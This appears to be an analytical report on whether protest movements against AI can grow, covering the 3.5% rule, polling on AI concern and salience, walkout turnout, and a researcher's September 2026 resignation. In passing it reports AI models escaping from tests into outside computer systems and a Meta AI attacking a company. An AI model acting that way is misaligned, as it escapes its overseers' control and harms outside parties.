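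In Chenoweth's account, a large, varied movement wins by persuading people who keep the government running to stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, police officers ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. A ruler who cannot rely on the police may have to leave within days. But a democratic government facing a march about AI doesn't depend on the police in the same way, and can wait for the next election.

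Democratic governments can also respond to a movement without granting its main demand. Matthews lists several methods, such as adopting a few of the movement's demands, offering its leaders official positions and diverting its energy into consultations. A campaign for a binding law on AI could bring out 12 million people and receive only a commission of inquiry. Under Chenoweth and Stephan's definition, that would be at best a limited success.

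On the other hand, a law is a much smaller concession than a ruler's resignation. Legislators pass laws that most voters have never heard of, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023 without mass protests demanding one. The share of the population needed to get an industry regulated may be well below 3.5%. We can't tell from the evidence on revolutions whether 3.5% is too high or too low for this purpose.

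Part of the mechanism might still apply to AI. Harvard Magazine reports that recent research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that carefully chosen pressure can set off a cascade of defections with very few participants. For AI, the people whose cooperation matters include the researchers who train the models and people at the companies that supply the chips. If a few hundred of them refused to work, that could have more effect than a million marchers, though nobody has tested this. A forecast based on this mechanism would need the share of a particular workforce that refuses to work, and 3.5% has no special meaning for that share.

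Whether Hong Kong's protest movement succeeded depends on how success is defined. The New World's *The “3.5% rule” needs protesting* calls the protests a spectacular counterexample because about two million people marched in a territory of roughly seven million and, in its view, achieved none of their aims. But the protests began in 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and the government withdrew it. Chenoweth also notes that pro-democracy parties won that November's local elections. In 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law that ended most open opposition. The movement won a reform within months but then lost the larger struggle over who governs Hong Kong, so an analyst must choose a definition of success before using the case as evidence.

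Belarus is a simpler case because the protesters wanted to remove President Lukashenko, and the dataset covers goals of that kind. The New World estimates that 10% or more of the population protested at the peak, yet Lukashenko remained in power. It gives no source for that estimate, and crowd estimates can be badly wrong, but even a third of that turnout would be close to the threshold.

Matthews compares the popularity of this weakly supported number among reformers with that of a protest tactic from the 1980s. American students built replicas of South African shantytowns to press their colleges to sell investments linked to apartheid. The tactic spread quickly from campus to campus because it was striking and drew reporters, but colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them. Activists had judged the tactic by the attention it received, which is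 much easier to see than its effect on a college's decision. A percentage short enough to fit on a placard can also spread because it attracts attention.

### Twelve million Americans

The United States has about 340 million people, so 3.5% is 11.9 million. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the 3.5% rule a "helpful yardstick" for Americans who oppose President Trump. Its largest tests so far are the No Kings protests, three days of demonstrations against Trump in thousands of towns and cities.

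The Daily Beast's *‘No Kings’ Was Biggest Protest in U.S. History* reported the data journalist G. Elliott Morris's estimate of turnout at the first No Kings protest, in June 2025. Strength in Numbers' *No Kings count* (2025) covers the second, in October. Researchers at American University say only that the third, in March 2026, mobilised "millions", and the most specific figure for it is the organisers' own.

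| Date | Source of estimate | People | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June 2025 | Morris | 4–6 million | 1.2–1.8% |
| 18 October 2025 | Strength in Numbers, median | 5.2 million | 1.5% |
| 18 October 2025 | Organisers | 7 million | 2.1% |
| 18 October 2025 | Strength in Numbers, upper bound | 8.2 million | 2.4% |
| 28 March 2026 | Organisers | More than 8 million | 2.4% |
| | Needed for 3.5% | 11.9 million | 3.5% |

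According to Strength in Numbers, the October No Kings protests were very likely the largest on a single day since 1970. The median turnout estimate is less than half of the 3.5% threshold, and the highest is about two-thirds of it. Because turnout fell short of the threshold, the rule can't tell us whether the protests should have succeeded. For the national walkout to freeze AI to reach 3.5%, turnout would have to grow about a thousandfold, even starting from a generous guess.

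Growth forecasts depend heavily on who does the counting. The organisers' figures rose from 7 million to just over 8 million in about five months. If that percentage growth continued, the protests would reach 11.9 million in the summer of 2027. Independent estimates rose only from about 5 million to 5.2 million in the four months from June to October 2025, and at that rate the protests would take about seven years to reach 11.9 million. An analyst who took the June figure from Morris and the October figure from the organisers would find rapid growth that appears in neither source. A sudden jump between two protests is a reason to check whether the counting method changed.

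The 3.5% rule counts participation in one peak event, so it is also a mistake to add up turnout from different days. Tanner cites estimates that between 15 and 26 million Americans, or 4% to 8% of the population, joined the Black Lives Matter protests at some point in the summer of 2020. Those shares exceed 3.5%, but these people marched on many different days. To compare the protests with the rule, an analyst needs the turnout on the largest day.

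Public approval of Black Lives Matter peaked at 67% that June, roughly ten times the share of people who protested. Chenoweth warns that a campaign that pursues a turnout target without wider support may become "a loud but wildly unpopular minority". Opinion polls taken in the same month as a large march can reveal this problem. If turnout rises while approval falls, the march may be making a law less likely to pass.

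### Five questions for a fixed-share claim

Anyone who says that a certain percentage is enough should be able to answer five questions about it. The answers are very different for the two familiar claims.

| Question | The 25% claim | The 3.5% rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of whom? | A closed group of 20 to 30 people who meet at random | The whole population of a country |
| Doing what? | Using a new name every time, whatever it costs | Attending the largest single event |
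| For how long? | About 45 rounds on average | One peak, with the goal achieved within a year |
| Against whom? | People with no stake in the old name | Governments and occupying powers, mostly undemocratic |
| Drawn from which cases? | Ten online groups, and a model fitted to similar games | Campaigns to topple governments, expel occupiers or secede |

Suppose a campaigner says that a US law to license AI development is close because more than 25% of Americans are worried about AI. Only the percentage matches the experiment, which used small groups and counted people who would not change their behaviour whatever others did. The campaigner is applying it to a whole country and counting anyone who told a pollster they were worried. The campaigner also ignores the companies that would fight the law. A forecaster could make a more useful estimate by recording how many people took part in past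 campaigns to regulate a powerful industry in a democracy, including those that failed. The answer would probably be a wide range, and the forecaster should use the whole range in the time test.

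## Measuring how far AI concern has spread

The time test starts from the number of people taking part now, which can't be taken from polls about AI. In autumn 2026, about three in four Americans told a pollster they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but about one voter in a hundred said AI had driven their vote, and a far smaller share of adults joined the national walkout.

### Concern since 2021

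A rise in concern means little unless the pollster asked the same question each time. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single moment. One exception is Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Each year Pew asks US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
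| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT first made AI familiar to most people. The share then barely moved for three years, even though AI systems improved enormously. Had it kept rising at the 2022–2023 rate, it would have passed 90% by 2026. This suggests that better AI doesn't automatically produce more worry.

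Pew's question can also miss changes in how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Answers to questions about particular harms have changed more. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

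The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI ending the human race. In November 2023, about 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported that the share had fallen to 36% a year later, and YouGov then recorded a rise after March 2025. An analyst who starts the trend in late 2024 will find faster growth than one who starts it in 2023. It is safest to use every available date, or to choose the starting date before looking at the figures.

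### Liberals and conservatives

The national trend on extinction combines a rise in concern among liberals with little change among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points, so the 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance. Some of it could still come from changes in who calls themselves liberal.

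Answers to questions about severity show a similar split. In a survey of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties are closer on milder questions. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited. An October AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast.

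The split may affect both parts of the time test. A movement that draws mainly on liberals can recruit through unions, campus groups and other networks whose members already protest together, which may speed up participation. But if limiting AI becomes a liberal cause, Republican legislators have less reason to vote for it, and the policy lag may grow. A forecaster should record concern separately for each party, since a rising national average could come entirely from people whose representatives already favour regulation.

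### Before and after September

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a natural point for comparing opinion before and after a wave of warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the cleanest published comparison. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The September poll surveyed 1,202 adults, and a shift of less than four points between two samples of that size could be chance. The warnings may therefore have changed this opinion slightly, but not dramatically.

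Fear of extinction may have responded more to the warnings, which were about extinction and not daily life. YouGov's figures for liberals fit that idea, but the comparison begins in 2023, so we can't separate the effect of one month from that of the previous three years. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings that September. In the earlier five-country survey, by contrast, concern about losing control of AI nearly halved in two years. Both results can be right, because someone can worry more about AI's effect on society while worrying less about losing control of it.

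The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could provide a better test by repeating its AI survey. It asked about 1,300 Americans a set of core questions in February and March, and asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. A third round would show how opinion changed after September, and the first two show how much the answers drift without such a dramatic event.

### How wording moves the headline

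In 2026, a journalist could truthfully have written that 27% of Americans were worried about AI, or 73%, depending on the poll:

| What the pollster asked | Answer counted as worry | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI drive humanity extinct? (The Argument, voters, May–June) | Likely | 27% |
| Which feelings describe your view of advances in AI? (YouGov, March–April) | Ticked "concerned" | 47% |
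| Are you more concerned or excited about AI in daily life? (Pew, June) | More concerned | 52% |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac, September) | Very concerned | 38% |
| The same question | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The polls' dates and samples differ, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. But nearly half of the people in Quinnipiac's 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. Quinnipiac also asked about AI that could "potentially" threaten survival, and people can say they are somewhat concerned about almost any potential catastrophe.

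Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related criticism of YouGov's question under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. Asking people how concerned they are about a possibility leaves it unclear whether they should take into account how likely they think it is. A parent may be very concerned about their child drowning while thinking it extremely unlikely. Pollsters can avoid the ambiguity by asking about probability and worry separately.

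Some of the worry recorded in AI polls may be a general unease about technology, which a campaign about AI would struggle to use. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is within the range of answers when polls ask about AI. A pollster could test whether naming AI matters by randomly asking half the sample about AI and the other half about "a technology".

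The choice of answers also affects the result. YouGov (2026) let people tick several feelings, and more of them chose "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%). Support for a pause varies even more with the options offered. The bill to pause AI development had 68% support in the September survey of voters. But when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% of adults wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many people would probably accept a pause if the alternative were doing nothing, but would choose something milder if they could. A march to "freeze" AI is therefore likely to draw more on the 30% than on the 68%.

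In mid-September, news sites used different terms to describe what appears to have been a single Politico poll. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) used "terrified" in its headline, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used "fear". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk". People can estimate that a risk is moderate without being afraid of it, let alone doing anything about it.

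### Salience

Measures of salience disagree even more than measures of concern, because some make AI compete with other issues and others don't:

| Poll (all 2026) | What respondents did | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, January–July | Named the country's most important problem, without a list | 1% in April, under 0.5% in other months |
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the biggest issue from a list | 1% |
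| The Argument, May–June | Chose their top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |
| Cygnal, after the midterms | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
| Poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, midterms | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |

Gallup (2026) interviews about 1,200 adults a month, so a result below 0.5% means fewer than about six people named the "advancement of computers/technology". In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup has no separate category for AI and may have counted complaints about AI taking jobs as unemployment, but only 1% named unemployment that month. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

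AI does little better when pollsters give people a list of issues to choose from. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. About as many voters chose AI as chose taxes and drug abuse.

AI looked far more important just before the election. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in AP-NORC's October survey included AI among the most important issues in their vote. But respondents could choose as many issues as they liked, and 85% included the economy and 64% the war with Iran. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in the same survey wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the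 next Congress. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it to lower the cost of living.

The results after the vote show the same contrast. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though they rated corruption, the cost of living and the war higher.

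The largest midterm survey, the AP Voter Poll, supports the lower figure. It covered about 80,000 voters, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that about 40% named the economy as the top issue, 30% democracy, and 10% each immigration and health care. Those rounded figures leave only about 10% of voters for all other issues combined.

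The 1% and the 56% are both right. Most voters can truthfully say that AI mattered to them, but very few would have abandoned a candidate they liked on prices for being weak on AI. The competitive questions are the better guide to votes, donations and marches, because people's money and time are limited too. The rating questions are more useful for predicting whether a legislator who votes to regulate AI will face a backlash. The two measures can also diverge on the same ballot. Voters sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local contests, where they could vote on that question without weighing it against the economy.

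Questions that make voters choose among issues also allow a rough comparison of concern before and after September. AI was the biggest issue for 1% of voters in Echelon's June survey, and it drove the vote of 1% in Cygnal's survey after the midterms. Because the questions differ and the figures are rounded, the share could have doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% and still appeared as 1% in both surveys, but it can't have risen to 10%.

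Politicians seem to have understood this. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring and found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named the cost of living. If staff had greatly underestimated how much voters cared, publicising the polls might have changed their behaviour quickly. Because staff estimates were close to voters' own rankings, a campaign has to change what voters rank first, which is harder.

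### Fear of extinction is not what makes AI a priority

Most voters who rank AI as a top issue don't think it likely to cause human extinction. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both.

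Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, so about two-thirds of the people who prioritised AI did not think extinction likely. They presumably cared about jobs, children, power bills or something else. About one in 14 voters who expected extinction prioritised AI, compared with about one in 18 of the others. With numbers this small, rounding could account for the difference.

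One explanation is that people give a pollster an answer about extinction that they have never thought through. Another is that they believe it but see nothing they can do. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but the survey doesn't distinguish indifference from helplessness. A follow-up question about whether a new law could reduce the danger would help separate the two. This matters to a campaign because people who have never thought about extinction may need to hear more about it, while those who feel helpless need to hear about a demand that could succeed.

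People who do prioritise AI may also have vaguer motives than campaigners assume. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the midterms, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents.

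### Counting participants

Small protests may have no independent attendance count. In the walkout of 20 October 2026, which included 50 rallies, two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office. If that turnout was typical, about 1,200 people attended nationally. The total would be 12,000 if the average rally was ten times as big. Even the lower figure could be too high, because some campus rallies may have drawn only a handful of people. The London march in November drew several hundred.

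Counting the walkout properly would not have been difficult. A few large cities usually supply most of the crowd at multi-city protests, so a team could have counted the ten largest rallies from photographs, then counted ten of the other 40 chosen at random and multiplied the second count by four. That would miss people who left work or class without going to a rally. Including them would require absence records or a survey, and a survey would not work for something that only one person in tens of thousands did.

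Membership lists and petitions produce bigger numbers than rallies but are harder to interpret. A membership total can include people who signed up years ago and never returned, and a petition can include duplicates and people from other countries. The march pledge is more informative than either, since each signature is a promise to turn up. When comparing organisations, an analyst should count people who did something in the past three months. Analysts should also avoid adding together the totals from several groups, because the same few hundred activists may belong to all of them. This double counting is apparent when a coalition claims a large combined membership but its joint rally is no larger than the rallies its member groups hold alone.

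### From worry to action

The United States has about 270 million adults. Combining Quinnipiac's figures, the 1% who rank AI first and the walkout estimate gives a rough picture of where people drop out:

| Group | Share of adults | People | Reduction from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% | 197 million | |
| Very concerned | 38% | 103 million | 2 times |
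| AI is the biggest issue | 1% | 2.7 million | 38 times |
| Attended a walkout rally | 0.0004% to 0.004% | 1,200 to 12,000 | 225 to 2,250 times |

There were between 16,000 and 160,000 worried people for every participant. The rows come from separate surveys, one of which covered only voters, and some marchers may have ranked another issue first. But no plausible correction would change the ratio by a factor of a thousand.

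Raising concern therefore can't do much by itself. If every adult in the country became concerned and the same fraction of concerned people marched as now, turnout would grow by only 37%. Deepening concern could do more, because "somewhat concerned" includes people who will never act. But even if only very concerned people march, making every adult very concerned would not triple turnout. Turnout is limited more by later steps, partly by salience and even more by how few people who already care about AI take part.

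Other movements have turned a far larger share of their sympathizers into protesters. About six in ten midterm voters disapproved of President Trump's performance. If a similar share of adults disapproved in October 2025, about one in 31 of them joined that month's No Kings protests, based on the median estimate of 5.2 million participants. At that rate, more than six million of the Americans concerned about AI would have marched. The anti-Trump movement had the advantage of a political party's supporters and a decade of practice, but the comparison shows that the share of concerned people who protest about AI is not a fixed feature of public opinion.

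We don't yet know why so few of the people who care most about AI took part. The walkout fell on a Tuesday, when many people can't leave work. Others may not have known anybody who was going, or may never have heard of it. The right remedy depends on the reason. If only 5% of the 2.7 million people who rank AI first had heard about the walkout, then between 1% and 9% of those who had heard went. That would be impressive, and would mean the campaign mainly needed publicity. If half had heard, fewer than 1% of them went, and more publicity would waste money. Campaigners could cheaply survey their own mailing lists to find out how many had heard, although people on those lists are more likely than others to know about the walkout.

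Most message tests are too small to show what turns worry into action. Trippenbach and co-authors tested messages on 1,063 people in 2025. Split into just two groups, a sample of that size can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in what people say. It can't detect a difference in how many march, because at the walkout's rate we would expect no marchers among a thousand people. Asking people whether they are willing to march is a poor substitute, since only about one in six of the Hong Kong students who planned to march did so. The researchers also work for campaign and policy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work, so it would help to have someone else repeat the test.

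A campaign with a large audience could test behaviour directly by sending different messages to random groups and counting who registers for an event. If one person in 1,000 registers after an ordinary message, detecting a message that doubles the rate would take about 23,500 people per group. Few campaigns have a mailing list that long, but online advertising can easily reach that many people. The campaign should also count who attends, since a message that makes registering feel like enough could raise registrations without raising attendance.

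Until someone has better counts, uncertainty about the walkout's turnout will carry over into any forecast. Growing to a million participants takes between six and seven doublings from 12,000, but nearly ten from 1,200. If participation doubles every six months, that difference shifts the date of reaching a million by about 20 months.

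## Telling a burst of attention from lasting mobilisation: the September 2026 resignation

In September 2026, one researcher's resignation drew far more attention to AI's dangers than any earlier warning from inside the industry. Within three months, six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House and Anthropic had delayed its next model. Yet the national walkout six weeks after the resignation probably drew between 1,200 and 12,000 people. A forecaster must judge whether the resignation started a movement or only a burst of attention, and how much of the later policy it caused.

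### Five days of attention

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced the resignation in seven posts on X. Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive story alongside the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in a reply that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) had reported this reply by half past midnight, San Francisco time, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

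On Wednesday, Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that the resignation came two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. That made it harder to claim that Coxon was trying to raise the company's value. On Thursday, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responded to Coxon's television appearances. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, rejected the forecast of extinction but defended Coxon against unsupported rumours, including one that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

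Published counts show how quickly the views arrived. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* gives nearly 76 million overnight, and Axios reported more than 115 million on Wednesday. Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million on Thursday afternoon, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave 169 million on Sunday. Assuming that Axios took its count on Wednesday evening, the rate fell steeply:

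| Period | Approximate length | New views | Views per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday evening to Wednesday evening | 22 hours | 115 million | 5.2 million |
| Wednesday evening to Thursday afternoon | 20 hours | 35 million | 1.7 million |
| Thursday afternoon to Sunday | 70 hours | 19 million | 0.3 million |

All four counts fit almost exactly with an hourly rate of views that halved about every 14 hours from the start. If so, half of the views came before lunchtime on Wednesday. A running total hides the decline because it can only rise, so people were still quoting a record figure after most of the attention had gone. An analyst needs counts of new views per day to see a burst fade.

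The number of views can also exceed the number of people reached. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views. Some of those people read the posts to object. For instance, in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) attributed the panic to a campaign by billionaires who hoped to profit from it.

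### Why this warning and not the others

Lichtenberg counts at least four comparable exits or mass statements since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many in its first five days. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 150 million in slightly less time, at least 150 times as many. Seniority can't explain these gaps, because Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, while hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

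One explanation is that recent events had made people more receptive. Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. That summer, Huamani reported, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and got into outside computer systems. When Wired asked why these posts had drawn wide attention and similar ones had not, Coxon also pointed to the recent escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

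Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area.

A prepared audience was not enough, because other warnings from the same weeks did not spread nearly as far. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, had warned a day earlier that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Pachocki outranked Coxon and had the same audience. The summer's events may have made a huge reaction possible, but something else must explain why Coxon's posts set it off. Search data could help separate the effects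 of the escapes from those of data centres. If data centres mattered more, people in counties with data-centre disputes should have searched for Coxon's name more often than people in similar counties without them.

Hubinger's reply is a better candidate for that missing factor, because neither Leike nor Sharma had such prominent public support from a colleague still in the job. With that support, reporters could present the warning as a common view inside the company. But the effect is hard to measure, because Hubinger replied before the first published view count and we can't compare the rate of views before and after. Hubinger may also have replied because the posts were already spreading. Hourly view counts for both sets of posts would help to settle this.

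Coordination played some part too. Lambert suspects, without direct evidence, that Coxon told advocacy groups about the plan in group chats and asked them to amplify it. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI. Lambert calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved seems to have expected it to spread so far. But campaigners often coordinate, so coordination can't by itself explain this exceptional success. Before a book launch in September 2025, for example, PauseAI planned events and told supporters that the coming weeks might bring the most awareness of extinction risk since 2023.

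The slower work of paid creators may have helped prepare the audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen video makers, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI had sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. That episode and the group's earlier collaboration drew 3.4 million views in total, about 2% of what Coxon's unpaid posts drew. But someone who follows three of these creators hears the warning from three sources they already trust. A survey could test whether that matters by comparing reactions to Coxon among people who had seen sponsored videos and similar people who hadn't.

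The remaining explanation is chance, which made different songs popular in different worlds of the music-market experiment. If Coxon's resignation was the fifth event of its kind and the first to spread this widely, the success rate so far is one in five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The evidence is consistent with the summer's incidents making a large reaction possible, Hubinger's reply making it more likely, and luck accounting for much of the rest. A campaign that waits for another such resignation is therefore relying on something it can't predict or arrange.

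### Broadcast or conversation

A broadcast reaches many people directly from one source, while in person-to-person spread each recipient passes the message to a few others. A broadcast usually gives each person only one contact, which is seldom enough if marching is a complex contagion.

Much of Coxon's reach plainly came from broadcast. Besides the Journal's story and Rogan's podcast, The Daily Wire lists coverage by Variety, Time, NBC News and Fox. On X, politicians with huge followings discussed the posts, and the site's algorithm recommends popular posts to people who follow none of those involved.

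The ratio of views to reposts offers a rough way to estimate how much of the spread came from ordinary users. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts and a million views, or 200 views per repost. At that ratio, 169 million views would require about 850,000 reposts. If Coxon's posts had far fewer, large accounts and recommendations probably supplied most of the difference. The method is crude because a single repost by a senator can produce more views than thousands by ordinary users. Tracing each repost back to the account it came from would be better, because person-to-person spread produces long chains, while in a broadcast most reposts come directly from a few accounts.

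Neither method captures conversations at home or at work. A pollster could ask people where they first heard about Coxon, whether they then discussed the news with someone they knew, and how many people raised it with them. Answers to the last question would show how many respondents heard about it from several people, which may be necessary before someone takes a risky or demanding action.

People who were alarmed also had nothing obvious to join. Forlini complained that Coxon didn't say what the public should do. Coxon mainly asked other AI researchers to use "this moment to call for different conditions". About a week later, Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, published a list of actions for supporters, such as contacting legislators and attending protests. If the early decline had continued, the posts were attracting almost no new readers by then. The lack of a clear request to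 the public may partly explain the low turnout at the October walkout, which was roughly one person for every 14,000 to 140,000 views.

### The staff of the AI companies

The people who build advanced AI form a second, much smaller network in which cascades could spread differently. They work in teams, know one another and can see who has spoken out.

This network was active before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Signing alongside one's bosses takes little courage, so the number is weak evidence of how many employees would defy them. But employees could see from the list that many colleagues shared their concern, which may have made it easier to speak in September.

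After Coxon's posts, people inside the industry went further than the letter had. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, supported the account, and Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board on the Wednesday. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people who build superintelligence will permanently lose control of it unless alignment becomes more robust.

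The people involved may have agreed already, although this looks like a cascade. Coxon worked on pretraining, while Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked on safety. If Coxon's decision had spread through close contacts, the first to follow should have been in pretraining teams. The pattern so far fits people with long-held views who saw a good moment to state them. To test for contagion, a researcher could check whether the employees who spoke in September had signed in July, and whether those who hadn't signed worked closely with people who had.

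The cost of speaking also differs greatly between employees. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares but still owned shares in OpenAI. Someone with no other savings would lose more by leaving. A count of public statements therefore can't predict resignations.

Agreement among the staff is weaker evidence of danger than the number of names suggests, because people who read the same internal research and eat lunch together don't form their views independently. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees sincerely shares Coxon's fears, but that life inside the companies distorts their judgement. But employees know how their own models behave, so outsiders can't dismiss what they report just because they agree with each other.

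### What the resignation changed

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

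It is tempting to credit Coxon with every AI policy that followed. Checking what was already under way gives a more modest picture:

| Event | Already under way before 8 September | What the resignation may have added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders-Casar bill to pause AI development | Introduced on 3 September | Publicity and a larger audience for the senators' briefing |
| Senate bill on safety testing | Lawmakers were responding to the summer's escapes | Speed, sponsors or both |
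| Amodei's call to slow down | More than 1,100 staff had asked for pacing, and Pachocki expected companies to slow | Pressure to answer a former employee |
| White House accord, 29 September | The escapes had raised security concerns | Some urgency |
| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November | Anthropic had promised to put safety before speed when they conflict | Probably little |

In Europe, too, the campaign for a pause began before the resignation. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), cited an attack by Meta's AI on a real company and asked the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause.

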